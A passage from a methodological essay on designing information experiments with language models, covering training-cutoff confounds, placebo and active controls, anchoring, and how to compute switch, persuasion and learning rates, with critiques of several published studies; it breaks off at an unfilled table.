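A recent fact can still be easy to predict. If inflation was 3.0% in the last month of the training data and 3.1% in the month after, the model could have estimated the second figure from the first. Researchers can measure how surprising a fact is by asking the model to predict it before they reveal it. Recent facts also go out of date as treatments, because the next model's training data may include them. A researcher who gives the same facts to an old model and a new one may then mistake a difference in training data for a difference in how easily context shifts their beliefs.

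Invented facts avoid this, since they aren't in any model's training data, and the researcher can make the number as large or small as the design requires. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar when they gave Gemma advice from a fictitious second model and varied its stated accuracy. But an invented fact may contradict something the model learned in training. A model that reads that US inflation was 14% in 2019 may reject the figure, and the experiment then measures how plausible the figure was. An invented country would prevent the contradiction, but the model's only prior beliefs about it would be those it can infer from real countries.

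Researchers can also label the fact as hypothetical, as some surveys of people do. This changes what the experiment measures, because a model told to suppose that inflation will be 5% can work out what would follow without accepting that inflation will be 5%.

### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

A third approach is to tell the model to answer as if it were living at an earlier date. Any later event can then serve as new information. Wu and colleagues used this method to simulate surveys dated as far back as 1990. They gave the model the survey date and instructed it, "Do not reference or rely on any events or developments that occurred afterwards." They also told it not to base its answers on official statistics and to answer as a typical person would at the time.

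They tested the prompt on six events: the September 11 attacks, the invasion of Iraq, the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and the declaration of the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked each simulated household whether it knew of the event, once with a survey date shortly before it and once with a date shortly after. The share answering yes was between 0 and 5% with the earlier date and between 98 and 100% with the later one.

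Wu and colleagues attribute the few early "yes" answers to news coverage leading up to the events. That explanation doesn't fit the pandemic well, because 5% of the households said in January 2020 that they knew COVID-19 had been declared a pandemic, although the disease did not yet have that name.

A more serious limitation is that the test uses direct questions about each event. A model can answer that it has no information about the Lehman bankruptcy even though the bankruptcy still makes its forecast for 2009 more pessimistic. A harder test would use questions whose answers depend on later events without naming them, like the 689 that *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) collected for this purpose.

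*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave nine models 470 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before a set date. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast equally well whether a question resolved before or after their real training cutoff. The paper concludes that such instructions fail.

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale. When they prompted the model as if it were in the past, its forecasts were about as good as standard benchmarks. Hidden knowledge of the outcomes would explain this difference. A simpler possible explanation is that a model prompted as if it were in 2015 has seen all the data up to 2015, while a model forecasting in real time lacks the most recent data.

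Wu and colleagues also compared results with and without information from after the survey date. In the standard version, households read an inflation rate that was already public when the survey supposedly took place. In the other version, which they call clean identification, the households read the rate for the survey month itself, which the government would publish a month later. For each survey they estimated

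posterior = α + δ·T + β·prior + γ·T·prior + error

where *T* is 1 for treated households and 0 for the control group. The ratio γ/β shows how much the information reduces the weight on the prior. It is 0 if treated households rely on their priors as much as the control group does, and −1 if they ignore them. Over about 50 surveys, the ratios from the two versions had a correlation of 0.54. In both versions, the ratio's correlation with actual inflation was 0.61.

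The 0.54 could largely be noise, because even two runs of the same version would not correlate perfectly. Wu and colleagues take it as a sign that using unpublished information makes some difference, though not to their economic conclusion. In the ten surveys that copy the human experiment, the two versions correlate at 0.88. When Wu, Xi and Xie kept the standard version but drew 200 new personas, the correlation with the original results for the same treatment was 0.63 (slides for *LLM Survey Framework*, 2026). Changing the personas in these ten surveys therefore altered the estimates more than changing the information did.

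The comparison also depends on the model following the instruction that the comparison is meant to support. GPT-4.1's training data run to June 2024 and the surveys end in 2023, so the model could have seen both the published and the "unpublished" rates. In that case, the rates were new to the model only if it ignored what it knew. The prompt also told the model not to base its answers on official statistics and then gave it an official statistic as the treatment, which may have weakened the response.

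Facts from after a model's release date are therefore the best choice for studying how it responds to new evidence. Plausible invented facts are a reasonable second choice. Instructions to forget are better suited to studying how a model plays a person from the past.

### Changing one detail without changing others

The treatment should also differ from the comparison text in only one respect. Haaland and colleagues consider this a main attraction of information experiments, because varying one feature of what people know lets the researcher attribute the effect to that feature. This is difficult in practice. The clean version of the survey by Wu and colleagues changed the inflation rate, but it also added that the figure had not yet been released. A model might give an unreleased figure more weight because it seems exclusive, or less because it seems unofficial.

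Changing one detail in a text may also change what readers believe about details it doesn't mention. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) reports that when a scenario describes a foreign country as a democracy, human respondents also change their beliefs about where the country is. An experimenter who compares support for attacking a democracy with support for attacking a dictatorship may therefore be measuring attitudes to different regions of the world. To avoid this, the versions of a scenario should differ in the detail being studied and leave beliefs about everything else the same, a condition the paper calls information equivalence.

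Language models make similar inferences. In Gui and Toubia's pricing experiment, changing one price apparently also changed what the model assumed about competitors' prices.

One remedy is to state the background details in every version. If both prompts give the competitors' price, the model doesn't have to guess it. Dafoe and colleagues found that this worked for the stated details and others closely related to them, but not for other details. Gui and Toubia warn that details added to a prompt may also receive more attention than they would in real life. They recommend explaining the experimental design to the model, for instance by saying that the price was set at random, so that the model has no reason to infer anything about the competition from it. But a model that knows it is in an experiment may try to guess which answer the experimenter wants.

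The researcher can also check directly for unintended inferences. Suppose the treatment adds a statement to the street performance dilemma saying that the chief of police opposes the event. A separate copy of the model can read the same text and estimate the probability that earlier events in the square led to injuries. If that estimate is higher than it is without the added statement, some of the effect on support for the performance may come from the inferred injuries rather than the chief's opinion.

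A researcher who wants to measure how the sentence about the police chief changes the model's answer should include the effects of everything the model infers from that sentence. These inferences are a problem when the researcher attributes the whole effect to the chief's authority.

### What each comparison isolates

The simplest comparison is a pure control, in which the model answers again without reading anything. If the prior comes from a fresh conversation, running this control is the same as collecting more priors, but if the prior and posterior come from the same conversation, the researcher needs a separate control.

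Compared with no text, a treatment text not only supplies the fact of interest but also makes the context longer, introduces a subject and a tone, and usually adds numbers. More comparison conditions can separate the effects of these differences. The table gives invented results for a model forecasting next year's inflation.

| Condition | What the model reads | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pure control | Nothing | 3.0% |
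| Placebo | An article about beekeeping | 3.2% |
| Placebo with a number | The same article, with a 5% loss of hives | 3.4% |
| On-topic text | An article about inflation, without a forecast | 3.5% |
| Treatment | The same article, with a forecast of 5% | 4.4% |
| Active control | The same article, with a forecast of 2% | 2.9% |

The treatment raises the model's forecast by 1.4 points over the pure control. Reading an article of any kind adds 0.2 points (3.2 − 3.0), an article about inflation adds another 0.3 (3.5 − 3.2), and the 5% forecast in the text adds the remaining 0.9 (4.4 − 3.5). A researcher with only a pure control would report 1.4 points and might attribute all of it to the 5% forecast.

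For these subtractions to work, the model has to handle each text the same way. If it summarises the treatment article, it should summarise the beekeeping article as well. The two articles should be similar in length and layout and appear in the same place in the prompt. In a persuasion experiment with ten rounds of conversation, the placebo is ten rounds on an unrelated subject.

Subtracting the active control from the treatment gives 1.5 points, the effect of replacing a 2% forecast with a 5% one. Both groups read the same article and saw a forecast, so the effects of length, subject and tone mostly cancel out. An active control also helps when some priors already match the treatment. A persona that expects 5% inflation has no reason to change its estimate after reading a 5% forecast, but it may well do so after reading a 2% forecast, and the comparison captures that change. In experiments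 with people, researchers can use an active control without deception by quoting two real forecasters who disagree.

But the 1.5-point difference doesn't show how much each forecast moved the answer. The 5% forecast might have raised it by 1.5 points while the 2% forecast did nothing, or the 2% forecast might have lowered it by 1.5 points while the 5% forecast did nothing. Comparing each forecast with the on-topic text without a forecast measures the two effects separately. Here the 5% forecast raised the answer by 0.9 points and the 2% forecast lowered it by 0.6.

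The progressive and conservative texts used by Geng and colleagues can serve as active controls for each other. GPT-5's share of conservative answers rose by an average of 7.2 points with the conservative texts and fell by 1.4 with the progressive ones, a difference of 8.6 points. But without a neutral text, we can't tell how much of that difference each set of texts caused.

### An experiment with both a control and a placebo

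*Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025) used both a pure control and a placebo, and its results show how much the choice between them can matter. The study appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2026, but the figures below come from the August 2025 manuscript. Seven models, all now old, answered as personas based on 7,580 participants in the New York Federal Reserve's consumer survey. Each persona first gave probabilities for ranges of future inflation and was then randomly assigned to one of ten groups. The control group read nothing, the placebo group read the US population growth rate, and the other eight groups read economic facts such as the mortgage rate or recent inflation. Each persona then gave a single inflation forecast.

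The table shows the average change in the forecast for the coming year, in percentage points. The treatment here is the current inflation rate and a projection for the next year.

| Model | No text | Population growth | Inflation and projection | Effect against no text | Effect against population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.62 | −0.35 |
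| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.68 | −0.49 |

All four models changed their forecasts even when they were given nothing to read. Zarifhonarvar links this drift to the change of question, since the prior was a set of probabilities and the posterior a single number. Llama's forecasts rose by 0.18 points with the inflation text and by 0.78 points without it, so a researcher who only compared forecasts before and after the text would have wrongly concluded that it raised them.

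GPT-4.1 gives similar answers with the control and the placebo. For Claude, the effect shrinks by almost half when measured against the placebo instead of the control. For Llama, the effect changes sign, because reading about population growth lowered its forecasts by about 0.75 points compared with reading nothing.

Llama's two figures are both correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the prompt. Adding the inflation text to an otherwise empty prompt lowers the forecast by 0.61 points. Replacing a sentence about population with the inflation text raises it by 0.14, but a difference of that size could be chance, and the manuscript's table of effects has no standard errors. A third comparison uses another group, which read the current inflation rate without the projection. Llama's forecasts changed by −0.17 points in that group, so adding the projection raised them by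 0.35. This third comparison is the one to use for measuring the effect of the projection itself.

Zarifhonarvar notes that combining inflation data with projections had opposite effects in different models. This could be ordinary learning from different starting points. GPT-4.1's average prior was 2.01% and Claude's was 3.48%, so a projection between the two should raise the first and lower the second. Adding the average changes to the average priors gives final forecasts of roughly 2.2 to 3.9% for the four models with no text, 2.2 to 3.6% with the population fact, and 2.7 to 3.3% with the inflation text. The forecasts were much closer together with the inflation text than in either comparison condition, which suggests that the models used its content.

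A related claim in the manuscript lacks a comparison of this kind. Zarifhonarvar concludes that the treatments had a homogenising effect because the standard deviation of forecasts fell sharply afterwards, from 2.29 to 0.30 for GPT-4.1. But the earlier figure comes from probabilities spread over ranges and the later one from single forecasts, and this change of format could reduce the spread by itself. Comparing the spread of final forecasts between the treated and control groups would separate the effect of the treatments from the effect of the format.

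### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring might explain why the population fact affected Llama even though it was meant to be irrelevant to inflation. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number that the person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

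The US population grows by about 1% a year or less, and a model that has just read such a figure might give a lower inflation forecast simply because the number is low. Other groups in the same experiment offer some support for this in Llama's case, since its forecasts rose more when the number in the text was higher. They rose by 0.04 points after the population figure, by 0.64 after the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, a little over 4% in 2025), and by 1.51 after a mortgage rate of 6.64%. GPT-4.1's forecasts did not follow this pattern, with changes of 0.23, 0.18 and 0.15 points.

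The pattern is only suggestive. Interest rates carry information about inflation, so a forecaster could reasonably respond to them. Anchoring also doesn't explain why Llama's forecasts were slightly lower with the federal funds rate than with no text, since that rate was above the control group's forecasts.

A proper test puts different numbers into the same irrelevant text. Suppose the beekeeping article reports a 1% loss of hives in one version and an 8% loss in the other, and the average inflation forecasts are 3.1% and 3.8%. The strength of anchoring is then

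(3.8 − 3.1) / (8 − 1) = 0.10

so the forecast moves by a tenth of the change in an irrelevant number. A value of 0 means no anchoring, and a value of 1 means that the forecast moves by the full difference between the numbers. If a real inflation forecast also moved the answer by only a tenth of its change, there would be little reason to believe that the model had used it as evidence. The irrelevant number should be in the same units as the answer, because a model may treat "8%" and "eight hives" differently.

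The test also matters when the model answers with a rating or probability. A report that "80% of residents object" contains both evidence about the residents and a number that the model could carry over to its answer on a 0–100 scale. Putting an unrelated 80% in the same position shows how much the number alone shifts the answer.

These results also show why one placebo text is not enough. If three unrelated texts produce about the same forecast, their average is a sensible baseline. If the forecasts differ as much as Llama's results suggest they might, none of the texts alone can represent "a text with no relevant information".

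### Blanking out the relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues tried to separate the information in a political book from its general character by removing the most relevant sentences. They chose three conservative and three progressive texts and ten of the survey topics. For each topic, they used a language model's numerical representations of sentences to find the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences closest in meaning to that topic. In one version, they replaced those sentences with "redacted content". In the other, they gave the model only those sentences.

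The table shows how often Grok 4 changed its answer after the conservative texts. Each percentage is out of 30 combinations of text and topic. The complete texts changed its answer in 27 of them (90%).

| Sentences selected | Selected sentences removed | Selected sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| 50 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Removing the sentences made almost no difference. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broad framing that builds up over the whole text rather than from information about the topic.

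The right-hand column doesn't fit this conclusion well. Ten sentences from the book alone changed 23 of 30 answers, and 50 sentences changed as many as the complete text did. If Grok 4 had needed the framing of a whole book, these excerpts should have changed far fewer answers. The results fit better with the idea that a little conservative material of almost any kind was enough to change its answers.

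Masking may also have left plenty of relevant material in place. If sentences average 20 words, removing 200 of them from an 80,000-word text takes out about 5%. A general argument against government regulation could affect an answer about gun control without resembling the topic closely enough for the search to select it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures similarity of meaning better than relevance. The standard reading prompt also begins with the work's title, and a model given the title *The Conservative Mind* can recall much of what the book argues, whatever the experimenters have masked.

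Another possibility is that any long text would have changed the answers. An unrelated text of equal length would test this, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a text or a condition with no text. The appendices instead test whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero. That test can't show that the texts had an effect, because random switching alone would also make the share positive.

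Random switching is unlikely to explain GPT-5's reading result. After researching five of the 14 works on the web, GPT-5 changed none of its 51 answers. If it switched 13.5% of its answers by chance, the rate reported for reading, the probability of no changes in 51 answers would be less than one in a thousand.

Grok 4's results also suggest that length wasn't the main cause of its shifts. On the 0–100 scale, its ratings moved away from its original side by an average of 10 to 56 points after each of the seven conservative works, but by only −1.0 to 1.2 points after each of the seven progressive works. If length alone were responsible, long progressive texts should have had a similar effect. This is not conclusive, because Grok 4 may have started out leaning progressive on these questions, as the other models did. A progressive text could then have strengthened its original answers while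 the text's length weakened them, leaving no visible change.

Of the conservative works on the list, Machiavelli's *The Prince* comes closest to a placebo, because it is a sixteenth-century book of advice to rulers and has little to do with gun control or student debt. Grok 4 changed 15.7% of its answers after reading it, compared with 51.0% after *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme. If *The Prince* is treated as a placebo, the content of the policy programme accounts for about 35 percentage points. However, the two texts may differ in length, and *The Prince* is still a political book. An experiment designed to include a placebo would use something like a gardening manual and ask the model to summarise it in the same way.

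A placebo text such as a gardening manual can show whether the politics of the treatment text matter, but not whether the model has changed its stated belief or is continuing the task it was given. In the reading prompt, the model was asked to summarise passages that "fully capture the spirit of the document", and it may have carried on in that spirit when it answered the survey.

### Making placebos out of treatments

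Writing a good placebo is difficult because it has to resemble the treatment in length, style and vocabulary. Shuffling the treatments, so that some subjects get a text written for a different case, solves much of this problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used this method. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and language models explained each prediction in up to 200 words. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then judged how large the error in each prediction was, choosing from four categories, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. For each judgment, the model saw the underlying data along with the explanation of that prediction, an explanation written for a different week, or no explanation.

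| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Written for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |

The real explanations made the judges more confident but not detectably more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the presence of a text rather than its content, because the placebo produced about two thirds of the increase.

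The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The real explanation differed clearly from none (*p* = .002), but the placebo's difference from none just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .051). The real and placebo explanations did not differ significantly either (*p* = .12), which does not show that they were equal. The effect could therefore come entirely from having a text, or partly from what the text says.

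A shuffled explanation also isn't neutral, because its figures are for the wrong week and could mislead a judge who trusts them or make a careful judge suspicious. Of the texts in the earlier table, it resembles the on-topic text without the key fact more than the article about beekeeping. It is therefore useful for isolating the effect of case-specific content, but less useful for measuring the effect of having any text at all.

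The safest design includes both a placebo and a pure control group, which receives no information. Nakazono (2026) plans to give Japanese households and language models the same survey and the same information in *Real-Time Inflation Expectations*, a trial registered in July 2026. The registration lists four groups of 250 people, who receive the Bank of Japan's inflation target, its inflation outlook, Japan's population growth rate (the placebo), or no information. The registered analysis compares the two inflation treatments only with the placebo. Japan's population is shrinking, so the placebo contains a negative number, which might lower the inflation forecasts of any model prone to anchoring. Comparing the placebo group with the pure control group would show whether it does.

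### When a placebo is the wrong comparison

Comparing the treatment text with a placebo removes the effects of length, format and the mere presence of a text from the estimate, but sometimes the researcher wants to include those effects. Suppose a company is deciding whether to put a 50-page policy manual into the context of its customer service model. If the manual makes the model's answers worse partly because it is long, customers will still get the worse answers. The company should therefore compare the model with the manual to the model without it. Comparing the manual with 50 pages on an unrelated topic would leave out the harm done by its length.

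In other cases, leaving the text out is unrealistic. A model that searches the web before answering will always have some pages in its context. To measure the effect of one misleading page, the researcher should replace it with the page that the search would otherwise have returned. This replacement is an active control, and the result depends on how accurate it is. The misleading page may have a large effect compared with an accurate page but none compared with another misleading page.

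Geng and colleagues make two claims that need different comparisons. Their general claim is that a model's stated beliefs change as context builds up. A gardening manual that changed Grok 4's answers about abortion would support this claim, and a pure control would be enough to measure the change. Their more specific result is that Grok 4's answers shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing political side. Readers will naturally assume that the politics of the texts caused the shift. To show that, the experiment also needs a condition in which the model reads the gardening manual.

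## Turning answers into an effect size

The same set of answers can produce several correct effect sizes that measure different things. Suppose a model supports the street performance in 80% of runs with no added text and in 50% of runs after reading an essay against it. If the researcher pairs each run without the essay with a run that had it, half of the pairs will disagree, so the researcher could accurately report that 50% of answers changed. The researcher could also report that support fell by 30 percentage points. Or, since opposition rose from 20% to 50%, the researcher could report that the essay produced 37.5% of the largest possible increase in opposition (30 of 80 points).

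### Counting changed answers

The switch rate is the share of answers that differ before and after the treatment. Suppose the model picks option A with probability *p* before the text and *q* after it. If the two answers come from separate conversations,

switch rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

where the first term covers changes from A to B and the second covers changes from B to A. When the text has no effect, *q* equals *p* and the rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives the 32% found earlier for a model that picks A 80% of the time. At 90% the figure is 18%, and at 95% it is still 9.5%.

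These rates have to be calculated separately for each question. A model that picks A in 80% of its answers overall might always pick A on four-fifths of the questions and always pick B on the rest, which would make its switch rate zero.

Subtracting the switch rate of a control group seems like an obvious correction, but it gives the wrong answer. The difference between the two rates is

[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

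so the real change, *q* − *p*, comes out multiplied by 1 − 2*p*. In the street performance example, the corrected figure is 50% − 32% = 18 points, although support fell by 30. For a model that starts at 50%, the corrected figure is zero whatever the text does. Even if the text made such a model choose A every time, half of the pairs would disagree, exactly as before. And if a text raises support from 80% to 95%, the switch rate falls from 32% to 23%, because the answers have become more consistent.

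Counting the two directions separately solves this. In the example, 40% of pairs go from support to opposition and 10% go the other way, and the 30-point difference is the fall in support. With no treatment, both figures would be 16% and the difference would be zero. This difference always equals the gap between the two shares in support, so the researcher can calculate it without the pairs.

Another approach is to ask each question several times in each condition and count how often the majority answer changes. With nine runs per condition, a model that picks A 80% of the time will give A as its majority answer about 98% of the time, so chance changes the majority answer in about 4% of comparisons. But this method misses many real shifts, because a drop from 80% to 60% in how often the model picks A would usually leave the majority answer unchanged.

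When a text pushes the model towards A on some questions and towards B on others, the changes cancel out in the average net change in shares. The researcher can instead average the absolute change on each question. Chance makes this average positive even if the text has no effect, so the researcher needs to compare it with the same calculation on two sets of control runs.

The formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) applies only to answers from separate conversations. A model that can see its first answer may repeat it almost every time, as Gemma did when it received blank advice. If the treatment group gives both answers in one conversation, the control group has to do the same.

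The plain switch rate is still useful for estimating how often a user will get a different answer on asking again. For that purpose, it should include chance switching. The rate then describes the model's consistency, and should not be attributed entirely to the context.

### Movement away from the starting side

Geng and colleagues rescale the difference between 0–100 ratings so that movement away from the model's starting side is positive. The rescaled difference tends to be positive even when the context has no effect, and the size of this bias can be calculated.

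Suppose a model's first rating is 70. The shift is 70 − *y*₁, where *y*₁ is the second rating, and we can split it into two parts:

70 − *y*₁ = (70 − 50) − (*y*₁ − 50)

The first part is the distance of the first rating from the midpoint, which is always positive. The second part is how far the second rating lies on the same side. If the two ratings are independent draws with an average of 50, the second part averages zero, and the expected shift is just the average distance of the first rating from 50. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, that is

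20 × √(2/π) ≈ 16 points

without any treatment. This is regression to the mean. The first rating determines which direction counts as positive, so whatever luck pushed that rating away from 50 later counts as movement when it fails to recur.

Most models are more consistent than this. Suppose that ratings on a given question vary around their own average *m* with standard deviation σ. The expected shift with no treatment is then

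2σ · φ((*m* − 50)/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With σ = 10, the spurious shift is 8.0 points for a question whose average rating is 50, 4.8 points at an average of 60, and only 0.1 at 80. The problem is therefore worst on questions where the model has no clear view, and those are the questions that researchers often choose because the answers have room to move.

None of this shows that the published shifts are noise. For chance alone to move GPT-5's ratings by the 29.2 points reported after debate, its two ratings would have to be unrelated, with a standard deviation of nearly 37 points around 50. Chance could produce smaller shifts, such as the 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B after factual persuasion, with much less inconsistency. Researchers can account for this noise by having the model rate the same statements twice with nothing in between, then subtracting the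 shift in that control from the shift in the treated runs.

A researcher can also prevent the bias by asking for three ratings in separate conversations. The first is used only to determine the model's side, the second serves as the prior, and the third comes after the text. Random error in the first rating is then unrelated to random error in the second, so the expected shift is zero if the treatment has no effect.

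Another problem with both methods is that a model can show a large shift just by becoming noncommittal. Suppose that after a long conversation, a model rates everything at 50. Ratings that started at 80 or 20 would all count as 30-point shifts, even though the model has not adopted the opposite view on anything. Reporting how many ratings crossed the midpoint, alongside the average shift, helps distinguish this from a reversal.

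### The persuasion rate

A text that raises agreement from 80% to 87.5% has moved the answers by only 7.5 points, but there were only 20 points left to gain. The persuasion rate takes this into account. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced it in 2007 to estimate what fraction of its audience Fox News had convinced to vote Republican, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of advertising, election campaigns, charity appeals and financial news. The formula, in percent, is

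*f* = 100 × (*y*_T − *y*_C)/(*e*_T − *e*_C) × 1/(1 − *y*₀)

Here *y*_T and *y*_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the message recommends, *e*_T and *e*_C are the shares that receive the message, and *y*₀ is the share that would have done it without the message. The formula follows from assuming that the message persuades the same fraction *f* of the unconvinced people it reaches in both groups, so that *y* = *y*₀ + *e* · *f* · (1 − *y*₀) in each group.

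The adjustment can be large. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raise voter turnout by one percentage point. Only 10% of the treatment group receives a mailer, and 80% would vote anyway, so the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

In most experiments with language models, exposure is simple. The researcher puts the text in the context of every treated run and no control run, so *e*_T is 1, *e*_C is 0, and the control group shows *y*₀ directly. The formula becomes

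*f* = (treated share − control share) / (1 − control share)

A rise from 20% to 50% gives 30/80 = 37.5%. A rise from 80% to 87.5% gives 7.5/20, which is also 37.5%.

GPT-5's share of conservative answers rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts, from a starting share of 21.6%. If the starting share can stand in for a control group, the persuasion rate is 7.2/(100 − 21.6), or about 9%.

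#### Can we call it the share converted?

It is tempting to read 37.5% as the share of unconvinced runs that the text converted. Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, show that this reading requires an assumption, which is that the text moves nobody in the opposite direction. They define the true persuasion rate as the probability that someone agrees with the message, given that they would not have agreed without it:

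θ = P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *Y*(0) = 0)

Suppose 20 of 100 subjects would agree without the text and 50 agree with it. If the text drives nobody away, the 50 consist of the original 20 and 30 converts from the other 80, so θ is 30/80 = 37.5%. But if the text drove away all of the original 20, which it might have, all 50 are converts and θ is 50/80 = 62.5%. The two shares alone don't determine where θ lies in this range. For the rise from 80% to 87.5%, the range is even wider, from 37.5% to 100%, because the text could have converted all 20 of the unconvinced while losing 12.5 of the other 80.

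People who distrust a source may well move away from what it recommends, and a model might do the same if it recognises an essay as manipulative. An experiment can partly check for this. If the model's answers to 100 different questions are stable, the researcher can ask each question with and without the text and see which answers changed in each direction, without having to assume that they all moved the same way.

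When one question is run repeatedly, each run appears in only one condition, so there is arguably no fact about which runs the text converted. The persuasion rate is then better described as the increase in agreement the text produced divided by the largest possible increase.

#### When the model chooses what to read

Exposure matters again when an agent decides for itself whether to open a document, as in the research task that Geng and colleagues used. Suppose an agent has access to a report supporting the street performance and opens it in half of its runs. Among those runs, support would have been 60% without the report and is 80% with it. In the other half, support is zero either way. Overall support therefore rises from 30% to 40%, and the full formula gives

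(0.40 − 0.30)/0.5 × 1/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 29%

This figure describes neither group of runs. Among the runs that opened the report, the persuasion rate was 20/40, or 50%, if the report dissuaded nobody. Among all runs, it could be as low as 10/70, or about 14%, if the report would not have persuaded the runs that ignored it. Jun and Lee criticise the standard formula because it divides the effect among those who read the message because it was available to them by a number that applies to everyone. They find that it often overstates the rate for the whole population. A researcher can avoid this problem by putting the report directly into the context, or by reporting the overall change of 10 points together with how often the agent opened the report.

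#### Other ways the rate can mislead

The persuasion rate works badly for effects in the unexpected direction. If agreement falls from 90% to 60%, the rate is −300%, which makes no sense as a fraction. Dividing the fall by the control share instead gives a loss of one third of those who agreed. The researcher therefore needs to decide before the experiment which answer counts as the target, and to report losses as a fraction of the control share.

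The persuasion rate is also unstable when most of the control group already agrees. If 95% agree, an error of one percentage point in the treated group's agreement changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

The method of averaging over questions can also change the result. Suppose a text raises agreement from 20% to 50% on one question and leaves it at 95% on another. The persuasion rates are 37.5% and 0%, which average to about 19%. Pooling the answers first gives a rise from 57.5% to 72.5% and a persuasion rate of about 35%, because pooling gives more weight to the question with more unconvinced runs. Either method can be appropriate, but results from studies that use different methods are not comparable.

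### The learning rate

When the treatment supplies a number, such as an inflation forecast, the researcher can ask how far the model moved towards it. Haaland and colleagues recommend estimating this learning rate with the regression

posterior − prior = β₀ + β₁ · (*T* × gap) + β₂ · *T* + β₃ · gap + error

where *T* is 1 for treated subjects and 0 for the control group, and the gap is the supplied number minus the subject's prior. The coefficients separate four kinds of movement:

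- β₀ is how much control subjects change their answers when their priors already match the number.
- β₃ is the fraction of the gap that control subjects close without seeing the number, for instance because they correct a careless first answer.
- β₂ is any effect of the text that is the same whatever the prior was.
- β₁ is the additional fraction of the gap that treated subjects close. This is the learning rate.

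Suppose a model's prior for inflation is 3% and the text gives a forecast of 5%, a gap of 2 points. The treated posterior is 4.2% and the control posterior is 3.2%, so the treated runs moved 1.2 points and the control runs moved 0.2 points in the same direction. Subtracting the control movement gives a learning rate of (1.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.5. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be 0.6.

That calculation assumes that β₂ is zero, which the researcher can't check with a single prior. The text might raise every forecast by one percentage point because it sounds alarming. To distinguish this effect from learning, the researcher needs some subjects with priors above the forecast. If a persona starts at 7% and the control posterior is 6.8%, learning at a rate of 0.5 would lower the treated posterior to 5.8%, while the alarming tone would raise it to 7.8%.

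A model asked the same question in its own voice gives much the same prior every time, so there may be no such variation to use. The researcher can vary the supplied number instead. Haaland and colleagues note that with an active control, the average learning rate is the difference in posteriors divided by the difference in the numbers supplied. In the invented inflation experiment above, forecasts of 5% and 2% led to answers of 4.4% and 2.9%, so the rate is (4.4 − 2.9)/(5 − 2) = 0.5. Part of that 0.5 could be anchoring, which the researcher can measure by supplying irrelevant numbers and doing the same calculation.

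#### What people's learning rates look like

Haaland and colleagues collected learning rates from experiments with people. Some of these experiments also asked again weeks later.

| Belief | Information supplied | Immediate rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Professional forecast | 0.39 | – |
| House price growth | Past growth | 0.18 | 0.13 after two months |
| Chance of a recession | Professional forecast | 0.32 | 0.13 after two weeks |
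| Cost of living in a city | Official statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 after five weeks |
| Own future earnings | Average earnings by college major | 0.08 | – |

Much of this variation probably comes from how directly the information answers the question. Official statistics on a city's cost of living nearly settle what the cost of living is, while average earnings are only a weak guide to what a particular student will earn. A rate of 0.9 therefore doesn't by itself show that a person or a model is gullible.

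The later rates have no direct equivalent for a model, because the effect disappears once the researcher starts a new conversation without the text. The researcher can test persistence only while the text is still in the context, by adding unrelated material after it and asking again.

### High learning rates without anything to learn

Zarifhonarvar estimated similar quantities for language models and concluded that the models update far more fully on new information than people do. The weight on new information ranged from 0.56 for GPT-4.1 to 0.98 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.10 to 0.40 for professional forecasters.

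The estimates come from regressing the posterior on the prior. If a persona's posterior rises by 0.3 points for every point on its prior, the weight on the prior is 0.3, and the method assigns the other 0.7 to new information. But this remainder includes everything that makes the second answer differ from the first. If 60% of the variation in a set of first answers is stable and the rest is random, asking again with no new information would give a slope of 0.6. The method would then assign a weight of 0.4 to new information, even though none was given.

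Zarifhonarvar's six published figures, for three models at two forecast horizons, match the averages over all ten groups in the experiment, including the control and placebo groups. In the control group, the supposed weight on new information for one-year forecasts was 0.35 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.93 for Llama. Llama's two answers were almost unrelated even when it received no information between them. The change of question format may partly explain this.

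The groups are more informative separately. The table shows the weight on the prior for one-year forecasts, calculated from Zarifhonarvar's regression.

| Model | No text | Population growth | Inflation and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
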